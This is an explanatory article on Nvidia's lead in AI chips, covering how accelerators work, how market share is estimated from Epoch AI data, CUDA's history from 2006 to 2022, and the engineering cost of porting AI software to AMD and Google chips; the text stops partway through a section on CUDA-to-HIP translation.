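# Nvidia's lead in AI chips and whether rival chips from large technology firms can erode it

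## What AI accelerators are and how Nvidia's share is measured

Nvidia is an American company, founded in 1993, that designs most of the chips on which developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It started with graphics chips for computer games, and its main AI product is still called a graphics processing unit (GPU). AMD and Intel, its older rivals, also sell AI chips to any buyer. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta buy Nvidia's chips in very large numbers and also design their own. Computing is the largest expense in AI development. Leading AI companies with available breakdowns put between 54% and 62% of their spending into chips and computing time, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

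Published estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 60% to about 90%, mostly because people count different things. Some count money, others chips or computing power. Some look at one quarter's sales and others at everything sold so far, and some leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, and most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, stores what it has learned as weights, which are numbers arranged in large grids, or matrices. To process text, the computer turns it into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a grid of weights, adds up the products and passes the result on to the next grid. Each number in the result is a sum that does not depend on the others, so a chip with thousands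 of small arithmetic units can compute many of them at once. An ordinary processor, with a few dozen cores built for varied instructions, computes far fewer at a time.

The chip also has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic units, which is often the slower part. For example, a language model with 70 billion one-byte weights might run on a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes. Its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so this takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, because it requires about 140 billion operations and the H100 can perform roughly 2,000 trillion a second at its peak. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by batching,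 which means the chip reads the weights once and applies them to many users' requests. This is why, as Tom's Hardware explains, a GPU reaches its highest throughput when it serves many clients at once.

Training, or making a model from data, processes very large batches and depends on arithmetic speed and fast links between thousands of chips. Inference, or running the finished model for users, depends more on memory. Both are large markets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

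A GPU has many small processors that work in parallel, and programmers can use it for almost any task that splits into similar pieces. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs are merchant chips, meaning any buyer can order them. A custom chip is an accelerator designed by or for one large buyer, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) or Amazon's Trainium. Its designers know roughly which models it will run, so they can give more of the silicon to matrix multiplication and leave out circuits their own software does not need. This makes the chip less flexible, and the buyer needs enough work of its own to keep the chips busy. Google specializes further by making some TPU versions mainly for training and others mainly for inference.

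### Who makes them

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but do not manufacture them. Nearly all of them send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data, comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and is the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The diagrams in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* show an H100 board with the processor in the middle and six memory stacks around it. Five of the stacks are active in the common versions.

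Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is the main exception. US export controls have restricted its access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

Nvidia's American rivals compete with it for the same memory and packaging capacity. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value. Even a rival with an excellent design has to secure both before it can gain share, and there has been little spare supply of either for most of 2025 and 2026.

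### Why 60% and 82% can describe the same market

Suppose Nvidia supplies 60% of the computing capacity sold in a quarter and charges twice as much per unit of capacity as its rivals. If the rivals' price is 1, Nvidia takes in 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the rivals take in 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so Nvidia's share of revenue is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4), or 75%. At three times the rivals' price, its share is 1.8/2.2, or about 82%. In general, a capacity share *s* and a price ratio *p* give a revenue share of *sp*/(*sp* + 1 − *s*).

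Nvidia can therefore lose revenue share by cutting its prices, even if it loses no orders. Comparing a revenue share from one year with a capacity share from the next also produces a large apparent change that is meaningless as a trend.

Share can also be measured by units, or the number of chips. One recent Nvidia chip does the work of several cheap ones, so this count makes a company that ships many small chips look bigger than it is.

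### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip companies do not regularly publish how many accelerators they sell, so every market share based on units or capacity is an estimate. The most detailed public estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and, more recently, the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon.

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from data-centre computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It splits this among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each part by an estimated average price. The result can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its update, the H200) and 3 million of the following Blackwell generation through October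 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above Huang's figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell. That seems decent for a method that relies on revenue and press reports of prices.

The other companies' figures are harder to estimate. Google orders its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and deals with TSMC. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch attributes roughly 65% of this to custom accelerators and about 90% of that portion to Google, then divides the resulting $12 billion or so by a modelled price per chip. AMD does not usually report its AI GPUs separately from its other data-centre products, so Epoch extrapolates from a few disclosures, chiefly that the GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025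 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department, which may have counted only chips made entirely in China) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch favours the higher estimate.

The method's most visible error was its estimate for Amazon. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated total shipments of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip at the time, at about 2.5 million, based on the size of Amazon's data centres and analysts' reports. Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million in February, and Epoch cut its estimate to match in March. Epoch also raised its figure for TPU capacity by 36% in January, after experts advised that Google switches to new generations faster than Epoch had assumed. Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure, and the size of these revisions suggests that the uncertainty is real.

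Epoch adds up different types of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a format now common in both training and inference, by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Each Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, each Nvidia B200 as about 2.5 and each Trainium2 as about 0.67.

This conversion rates each chip only by its peak speed. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, which helps a good deal in inference, but it counts as one H100. The H20, a version that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules for China, counts as only 0.15, but it is worth far more than that for generating text because its memory is faster than the H100's. The conversion also leaves out the links between chips and the software that determines how much of the peak speed a user gets. If rival chips run further below their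 peak than Nvidia's do, capacity shares understate Nvidia's lead.

Epoch AI has started to address the first part of this problem. Its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026 and listed in *AI chips*, adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. The choice of measure matters a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on the new index, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

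### Shares by supplier

The first three columns below compare units, capacity and money for July to September 2025. They are sums of the chip-by-chip rows that Epoch AI published in January 2026, with Amazon's number lowered in line with the March revision. The last column shows the installed base, which is all the capacity sold up to the end of 2025. Epoch gives Nvidia's figure directly, and the others are its estimate for each supplier divided by a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. AMD's estimate runs only to September.

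| Supplier | Chips sold, Q3 2025 | Capacity sold, Q3 2025 | Spending, Q3 2025 | Installed capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 42% | 64% | 79% | over 66% |
| Google | 32% | 21% | 7% | about 20% |
| Amazon | 13% | 6% | 3% | about 5% |
| AMD | 5% | 5% | 4% | about 5% |
| Huawei | 8% | 4% | 7% | about 4% |

Nvidia sold roughly 40% of AI chips that quarter and received nearly 80% of what buyers spent on them. Its average chip provided 2.3 H100-equivalents of computing power, compared with about 1.0 for Google's. Customers paid Nvidia about $16,600 per H100-equivalent, 2.1 times the $7,900 average for other companies' chips, so the real market was close to the first case in the worked example.

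The spending column, though, counts Google's chips at the price Google pays Broadcom and Amazon's at roughly what they cost Amazon, since neither company was selling chips to outsiders. If TPUs were counted at Nvidia's price per unit of capacity, Nvidia's share of spending would drop from 79% to about 66%. Part of that drop will happen even if the market doesn't change, because Epoch plans to use outside customers' prices once Google sells TPUs to companies such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Huawei's chips, by contrast, cost more per unit of capacity than Nvidia's, probably because Chinese buyers have only limited access to the alternatives.

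These distinctions help classify most of the published figures. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026) gives Nvidia about three-fifths of AI computing power as of November, which is a capacity share. The BBC puts Nvidia at about 78% of the market for high-end AI chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to a December 3 article from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *輝達掌高階AI晶片近八成版圖 年營收衝破2100億美元* (2026). The article does not state the basis, but the number looks like a share of revenue. Michael Cembalest, chair of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, puts Nvidia's share of AI chip revenue at 83% for 2023 to 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026).

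Estimates of Nvidia's share near 90% make sense if only merchant chips are counted. Nvidia had about 87% of combined spending on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in the third quarter of 2025, and 95% when Huawei is excluded. These figures leave out Google and Amazon, which were two of Nvidia's three largest challengers by capacity.

Epoch's figures slightly overstate Nvidia's share because they leave out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and the start-ups. Epoch thinks these make up less than 10% of the world's installed AI computing power. If they made up a full 10%, Nvidia's share would fall from 66% to about 60%.

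### Growth and the trend since 2022

The market has grown so fast that a company with a constant share sells far more each year. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, the year of the H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier fit to the whole period from 2022 gave growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. More than half of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the installed base at the end of 2025 had shipped that year.

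When installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5). Nvidia's past sales therefore do little to sustain its share of capacity. If its share of new sales fell overnight from 66% to 50%, its share of installed capacity would be about 56% a year later, most of the way to 50%. In a market with slow growth and long-lived equipment, the same shift could take a decade.

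So far the data show no such fall. In Epoch's January 2026 figures, Nvidia had 62% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, 65% in the last quarter of that year and 61% in the third quarter of 2025. Using the corrected number for Trainium2 would raise the first and last of these shares by two or three points. Total capacity sold per quarter rose about fourfold over the same seven quarters.

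The rivals' shares changed much more than Nvidia's. Google's share of capacity sold rose from 13% in early 2024 to about 20% in the third quarter of 2025, while AMD's fell from 12% to 5% in the last year of that period. For 2023, Epoch has data only on Nvidia and Google. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined capacity sold was 79% in the first quarter of 2023, 87% in the third, as H100 sales rose sharply, and 75% in the third quarter of 2025. Google has been gaining on Nvidia since late 2023, and up to the autumn of 2025 it gained about as much share as Nvidia's other rivals lost.

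The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, or 2 million H100-equivalents. If total sales followed the 2.5-fold trend, they rose from about 3.7 million H100-equivalents a year earlier to about 9.3 million, and TPUs made up a little over a fifth of them, much the same as before. Google's share may well have been higher, because Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its newest generation, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July, and a lull between generations would pull total sales below the trend.

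### Inference, and orders for the future

There is no comparably solid estimate for inference alone, because most accelerators can handle both training and inference. A company may train on a chip one month and serve users with it the next, so sales records don't show how much each chip is used for inference. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described Nvidia's dominance in June as extending from training deeper into inference. If that holds up, it would be bad for challengers, since several custom chips target inference in particular. The article describes a trend, however, and measuring it would require usage records from the largest operators.

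Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest US hyperscalers (companies with the biggest fleets of data centres), owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total, most of it in its own TPUs. Nvidia had supplied most of the capacity at the other four, according to Epoch AI, so its share could change quickly if a few companies decided to buy different chips.

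Cembalest also reports a more worrying figure for Nvidia, whose GPUs make up only 39% of the computing infrastructure that frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already arranged to buy. The headline in 东方财富网 presents this as a fall from 83%, which overstates the change because the 83% is Nvidia's share of past revenue from all buyers, while the 39% is its share of future orders from a few labs. One of them, Anthropic, is the largest outside user of Trainium and also a customer for TPUs. If the 39% refers to capacity, and Nvidia charges twice as much as its rivals for the same capacity, it would still receive about 56% of the spending. Even so, 39% is far below Nvidia's 64% share of capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025, and these labs are among the fastest-growing buyers of computing.

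## How Nvidia gained its lead in deep learning, 2006 to 2022

Nvidia's lead in AI grew out of CUDA, a platform that opened its graphics chips to scientists and other programmers in 2006. CUDA was not an AI project, and by Nvidia's own account it made no money for ten years. Researchers began training large neural networks on the chips around 2009. By the time AMD and Intel took that use seriously, most of the field's software ran on Nvidia hardware.

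### From graphics to CUDA

Early graphics chips ran a fixed series of steps to draw each picture. In 2001 and 2002 Nvidia made some of these steps programmable, so that game developers could write short programs, called shaders, to change the lighting or texture of each point. Ian Buck, then at Stanford, told The Next Platform that early shaders had only four or eight instructions but ran on a million pixels, sixty times a second. Buck's group saw that matrix multiplication could also be done by running a short program on many pieces of data.

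Nvidia's gaming chips were fast enough to be worth using for scientific calculations, even though they were built for graphics. The GeForce 6, released in 2004, could perform 108 billion operations a second, against 8 billion for an ordinary processor of the time, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, a company history by Dally and Keckler, who work at Nvidia, and Kirk, its former chief scientist. But the chip accepted only graphics as input and could write only to the screen's memory, so a physicist who wanted to use it had to express the calculation as a scene made of textured triangles.

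Buck had developed Brook, a programming language that spared programmers most of the work of expressing calculations as graphics. Nvidia hired him in 2004 to work on a successor, and introduced CUDA in November 2006 together with the first chip built for it, the G80. The software followed in 2007, which is why BTW Media treats the two reported launch dates as separate milestones. With CUDA, a programmer doesn't have to express a calculation as graphics at all. The programmer writes a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it on different pieces of data. The copies can share results through a small, fast memory on the chip.

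Nvidia made CUDA easier to adopt by basing it on C, a language that most scientific programmers already knew. Buck told Computer Weekly in *CUDA at 20* (2026) that inventing a new language "would have been the academic thing". Nvidia also kept later chips compatible with earlier code, and programmers had to convert only the slowest part of an application. That part is less than 10% of the code, and sometimes as little as 2%, according to *Ten Years Later*, an essay by Nicholas Wilt, who wrote *The CUDA Handbook*.

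### Ten years without a profit

At first only one graphics card, the GeForce 8800, supported CUDA. Nvidia then extended support to the whole GeForce range, including cards for gamers who would never use it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2026 (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*) that programmers choose a platform mainly by its installed base, because they want their software to reach many people. GeForce cards sold in the millions, and any student who had one could try CUDA. Nvidia also paid for CUDA centres at universities, and Kirk taught a graduate course at the University of Illinois that became a standard textbook.

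Huang says CUDA raised the cost of each chip by 50% at a time when Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 35%. On a chip that sold for $100, the cost would have risen from $65 to $97.50, leaving $2.50. He also recalls Nvidia's market value falling from about $7 billion to $1.5 billion.

CUDA probably reduced Nvidia's profits, but the company's accounts suggest it didn't come close to eliminating them. Gross margin rose to about 46% in the fiscal year to January 2008, CUDA's first full year. It fell to 34% the following year, but that was the year of the financial crisis, and Nvidia also took a $196 million charge for faulty laptop chips. Investors therefore had reasons other than CUDA to sell the shares.

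They did dislike the project, though. Nvidia's share price had dropped 70% by the end of 2008. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, and board members worried about a hostile takeover. These details come from Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an independent history by Timothy B. Lee that quotes the journalist Stephen Witt on those years.

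Most of the customers Nvidia found were in scientific computing. For them, it added high-precision arithmetic and error-correcting memory to its 2010 chips. In November 2012, Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, became the world's fastest supercomputer. Scientific computing was a respectable business for Nvidia, but small compared with games.

### The experiments that brought GPUs into deep learning

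A Microsoft group ran neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs) as early as 2006. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) were the first to show what GPUs could do for very large networks, in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. Working at Stanford, they compared a computer's dual-core processor with the GeForce GTX 280 in the same machine, a gaming card with 240 small cores and one gigabyte of memory. Their main test was one layer of a deep belief network, an early type of neural network that learns patterns from unlabelled data. The table shows how long each chip took to process a million training examples.

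| Weights in the layer | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

The GPU's training time grew roughly in proportion to layer size, while the CPU's grew much faster, so the GPU's advantage was largest for models that researchers had been unable to train at all. Raina and colleagues cut the training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Published networks of this type had at most a few million weights. The speedup was smaller for a second method, sparse coding, at between 5 and 15 times.

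The comparison seems fair, since the team used the fastest processor software it could find. To reach these speeds, the team had to limit data transfers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the GPU spent only 0.5% of that time calculating and the rest waiting for data to move in and out of its memory. So the team kept all the weights on the card permanently and sent over training examples in large batches.

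The same year, Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train a network that recognized speech. Hinton then told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He also emailed Nvidia to ask for a free one, but the company refused.

In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, changed the field with a network later known as AlexNet. They and Hinton entered it in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The contest counts an error when the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

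AlexNet had 60 million weights and was too large to train in the three gigabytes of memory on a GeForce GTX 580, a gaming card that cost about $500. Krizhevsky therefore split the network across two cards, and he wrote the CUDA kernels by hand. Training took five to six days. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would still have won easily.

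Understanding AI says the GPUs made training hundreds of times faster than it would have been on an ordinary processor. Nvidia, which had no reason to understate the speedup, put it at 10 to 20 times for neural networks in *Accelerating AI with GPUs*. At that rate, each attempt to train AlexNet on an ordinary processor would have taken roughly two to four months. The researchers could perhaps have trained it once, but they would have had little chance to find out which design worked.

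AlexNet's design was similar to that of networks Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwritten cheques, which had about a thousandth as many weights. AlexNet also needed ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team had spent years assembling, and GPUs, which were the only one of the three that a company sold.

### cuDNN and the research frameworks

After AlexNet, many groups wanted to train such networks, but few had a programmer like Krizhevsky who could write the kernels. In 2013 Bryan Catanzaro, a researcher at Nvidia, proposed a library of ready-made kernels. According to an extract in Air Mail from Witt's biography of Huang, Nvidia's software team panned the prototype, and Catanzaro then went directly to Huang. Huang spent a weekend reading about neural networks, and by the middle of the year he was calling the proposal the most important project in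 the company's history.

Nvidia released the cuDNN library in 2014 so that programmers would no longer have to tune kernels for each type of chip and retune them whenever a new chip arrived (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, *cuDNN*, 2014). The paper reported that adding the library to Caffe, a popular program for image networks, made Caffe 36% faster and reduced its memory use.

The 36% gain was modest compared with the earlier speed-ups because Caffe already ran on GPUs. I think cuDNN's larger effect was to shift the work of tuning kernels for each new chip to Nvidia's engineers. Everyone else got the benefit by updating a free library.

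Most researchers never called cuDNN directly. They described a network in a few lines of code using a framework, which picked the kernels to run it. Caffe, Theano and Torch all adopted cuDNN, and so did the two frameworks that later dominated, Google's TensorFlow (2015) and Facebook's PyTorch (2017). A student who installed any of them on a PC with a GeForce card had a fast, working system the same day. AMD released its equivalent of cuDNN in 2017, three years after Nvidia, and by then a generation of researchers had learned deep learning on Nvidia cards.

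### Servers, tensor cores and networks

From 2016 Nvidia designed more of its hardware for deep learning. Its first AI server, the DGX-1, cost $129,000 and held eight P100 GPUs. Nvidia introduced a fast connection called NVLink with the P100, which linked the eight GPUs so that they could work on one model. Huang delivered the first unit to OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, in August 2016.

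Nvidia made a bigger change to the chip itself with the V100 in 2017, when it added units called tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third in response to a single instruction. A GPU has to fetch and decode every instruction before carrying it out, and tensor cores spread this overhead over 64 multiplications and 64 additions instead of one of each. The V100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers was 125 trillion operations a second, about six times the P100's 21 trillion. Google's first TPU, in use since 2015, already had a large unit for matrix multiplication, but the V100 could also run any CUDA program.

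Dally and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's GPUs became 317 times faster at inference between 2012 and 2020. This count is generous because it compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 8-bit arithmetic in 2020, and 8-bit numbers take far less circuitry to multiply. The 2020 figure also includes a doubling that applies only when half of a model's weights are zero. Still, most of the gain was usable in practice because neural networks tolerate low precision well. Software also helped, making some training tasks in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, run up to 2.1 times faster on unchanged hardware.

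As models outgrew a single server, the network between servers began to limit training speed. When many GPUs train one model, each works on different examples, and after every step they must combine their corrections to the weights. With the usual method, each machine sends about 4 gigabytes per step for a model with a billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers. This takes more than 3 seconds over a 10-gigabit Ethernet link, and the GPUs may be idle for much of that time. Over a 200-gigabit link it takes about 0.16 seconds.

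Mellanox, an Israeli-American company, was the main supplier of InfiniBand, the fastest widely used network for connecting servers. Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox in March 2019 for $6.9 billion, reportedly outbidding Intel, and completed the purchase in April 2020. Nvidia could then sell the GPUs, the links within each server and the network between servers as one product. By 2021, Nvidia's own training cluster, Selene, connected 4,480 GPUs this way.

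Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022. It was roughly three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, at calculations with 16-bit numbers. It also added an 8-bit format and circuits for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, as H100 shipments were beginning.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $339 million in the fiscal year to January 2016, about 7% of its total. It reached $3.0 billion in the year to January 2020 and $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023, which was more than half the total, although the last figure includes Mellanox's products. CUDA therefore began to pay off about when Buck says it did, ten years after its launch, but most of the gain came later.

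### What AMD and Intel were doing

Nvidia's main rival, ATI, announced a scheme for general computing on graphics chips, called Stream Computing, shortly before CUDA, according to GfxSpeak's *2007*, a trade report from the time. ATI's Radeon HD 4870, released in 2008, had a higher peak speed than the GTX 280 that the Stanford team used (1.2 trillion operations a second against 0.93 trillion) and cost less than half as much at launch.

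But ATI now belonged to AMD, which had bought it in October 2006 for $5.4 billion, much of it borrowed. AMD lost $3.4 billion in 2007 and $3.1 billion in 2008, and spun off its factories in 2009 to stay in business. In 2015 it still spent only about $0.95 billion on research and development for ordinary processors and GPUs, while Nvidia spent $1.3 billion, mostly on GPUs and their software. AMD could hardly have afforded a decade of unprofitable work on a programming platform.

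AMD relied instead on OpenCL, a shared standard. Apple had developed it as a non-proprietary way to program parallel chips, as the IEEE Computer Society recounts, and handed it to the Khronos Group, an industry consortium. OpenCL programs could run on chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, but not equally fast, so somebody still had to tune the kernels for each chip. No company had as much reason to do this for OpenCL as Nvidia had for CUDA. In 2016, AMD started again with its own platform, ROCm.

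Intel, which had plenty of money, was developing Larrabee, a graphics chip made of many small cores that could run the same basic instructions as Intel's ordinary processors. It cancelled the graphics version in December 2009, a few months after Pat Gelsinger, the executive who had championed Larrabee, left the company. Gelsinger returned as chief executive in 2021 and later called Nvidia "extraordinarily lucky", implying that Intel would have led in AI hardware if it had kept Larrabee (PC Gamer, *Intel CEO laments Nvidia's 'extraordinarily lucky' AI dominance*).

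Intel's experience with Xeon Phi casts doubt on this. Intel reused Larrabee's design in this line of accelerators, which it sold to supercomputing centres from 2012, and by 2013 the world's fastest supercomputer contained them. The line was never widely used for deep learning, and Intel phased it out at the end of the decade. Existing programs would run on a Xeon Phi, but programmers had to rewrite the demanding parts to make them fast, which was about as much work as moving them to CUDA. The cards also cost over $2,000 and were no use for games, so few students had one at home. Intel released a version aimed at deep learning only in late 2017, months after the V100. Keeping the graphics version might have put the chips in enough homes, but Intel would still have needed something like cuDNN.

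### Foresight and luck

Nvidia did not foresee deep learning when it created CUDA. Huang hoped that scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, according to Understanding AI. The company's refusal to send Hinton a free card suggests that neural networks were still a low priority in 2009. A LessWrong *Book review* of Witt's biography quotes Huang describing the company's success as "luck, founded by vision".

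Huang did foresee that many kinds of software would benefit from parallel chips, and that programmers would need a cheap and stable way to use them. This broad bet needed only one large application to succeed, but it was still risky. Huang told Stratechery in *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that there were once 10 to 30 parallel computing companies and that only Nvidia survived, because it tried to work alongside ordinary processors instead of replacing them. The strategy may well have helped, but it is hard to tell how much from one survivor among so many failures. Nvidia also had income from its large games business while it waited.

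The case for foresight is stronger after 2012. AMD and Intel could read AlexNet's public results as easily as Huang could, and Nvidia released a tuned library within two years and a dedicated server within four. Catanzaro answered Gelsinger by saying that Intel had lacked vision and execution, 3DTested reported in *Intel CEO says Nvidia’s AI dominance is pure luck*. Catanzaro is not a neutral source, and Kirk's claim in Air Mail that Huang understood the importance of AI "before anybody" is overstated, since Google bought Hinton's start-up for $44 million within months of AlexNet. Gelsinger has since given Huang some of the credit, saying at Nvidia's own conference that Huang "just stayed true" to this kind of computing, according to TechPowerUp.

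## CUDA and the cost of moving software to another chip

Most AI developers depend on CUDA only through PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries. Moving to another chip may change only a few lines of their own code, but somebody has to supply a fast and correct replacement for the Nvidia software underneath. Chip makers and open-source projects have mostly done this for popular models on a single server. New models, custom code and large clusters still take substantial engineering work, though AI agents made some of it much easier in 2026.

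### One operation, from PyTorch to the chip

In PyTorch, `x @ W` multiplies a batch of inputs by a grid of weights. On an Nvidia GPU, this line runs as follows:

1. The developer has placed `x` and `W` on a device that PyTorch calls "cuda". AMD's version of PyTorch keeps the same name, so existing programs run on AMD's GPUs without edits at this level.
2. PyTorch looks up matrix multiplication in a table with an entry for each type of device. The table is open source, and any chip maker can add entries.
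3. The entry for Nvidia GPUs calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library of matrix routines. It picks one of many ready-made kernels to suit the size of the matrices and the number format.
4. CUDA's runtime and driver load the kernel onto the GPU and start thousands of copies of it.
5. The kernel moves blocks of `x` and `W` into the chip's fast memory and feeds them to the tensor cores. Its machine code runs only on Nvidia chips, and often on only one generation of them.

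The library, runtime and kernel are therefore specific to Nvidia, but the code the developer sees is not. PyTorch can compile several operations into one kernel so that the GPU reads and writes memory less often, and it usually writes that kernel in Triton, an open language. If the model is spread over several GPUs, PyTorch also calls NCCL, Nvidia's library for passing data between them.

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU |
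|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch |
| Matrix routines | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt, AITER | generated by the XLA compiler |
| Language for custom kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL, MoRI | generated by the XLA compiler |

Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from tuning that users never notice. For example, one PyTorch setting lets cuBLAS shorten 32-bit numbers to a 19-bit format that the tensor cores accept. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the speedup at up to eight times for large matrix multiplications, with negligible loss of accuracy. A rival must get hundreds of such choices right in its own library before its chips come near their peak speed.

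### What a team has to redo

Chip makers already supply kernels for standard operations, so most of the work of moving a model to another chip is in its new features. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model released in April 2026, mixes three types of attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) across 43 layers. It also chooses among 256 "experts", or sub-networks, for each token. According to AMD, each of these features broke an assumption in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training program. AMD's engineers had to rework the code before they could train the model on the MI355X, the company's main AI chip of 2025. New designs also need new code on Nvidia chips, but the designers have usually written it already because they developed the model on those chips.

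The team then has to check the numbers. Two chips may produce slightly different outputs because they add the same figures in a different order and round differently, so engineers must tell harmless differences from bugs. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, describes tests of the model DeepSeek-R1 across several AMD servers. The model scored above 95% on a set of school mathematics problems, but close to zero with a common optimization turned on. AMD has fixed that bug. In another case, the model wrote fluent but wrong answers because a kernel was reading uninitialized memory. After a patch for that second bug, accuracy still fell from about 94% to 80% when the system handled exactly 64 requests at a time. Such bugs are hard to detect because the system doesn't crash, and a team that measured only speed would have missed them.

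The libraries that handle communication between chips must be ported separately, since they depend on the network hardware as well as the GPU. Until June 2026 AMD maintained its own copy of NIXL, the Nvidia library that moves a model's working memory between servers. Nvidia's maintainers then accepted AMD's changes, which should save AMD from reapplying them at every update.

Debugging and testing continue for as long as the chips are in use. In July 2026, Nvidia's network card was tested nightly on Kubernetes, the software most companies use to manage inference servers, but AMD's was not. Engineers also have to learn new tools, and some of what they learn goes out of date. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, has a different instruction set from the MI355X, so many kernels need rewriting and both versions need testing. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, whereas AMD's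 earlier data-centre chips used groups of 64. This should make the switch easier for engineers coming from CUDA but create extra work for those who have already switched.

### Portable languages, compilers and translators

HIP, AMD's programming language, imitates CUDA almost function by function. A tool called HIPIFY parses a CUDA program and rewrites it in HIP, as *HPCTransCompile* (2025) explains. This works well for ordinary code but badly for the fastest kernels, which contain instructions for Nvidia's tensor cores and assume Nvidia's memory sizes.

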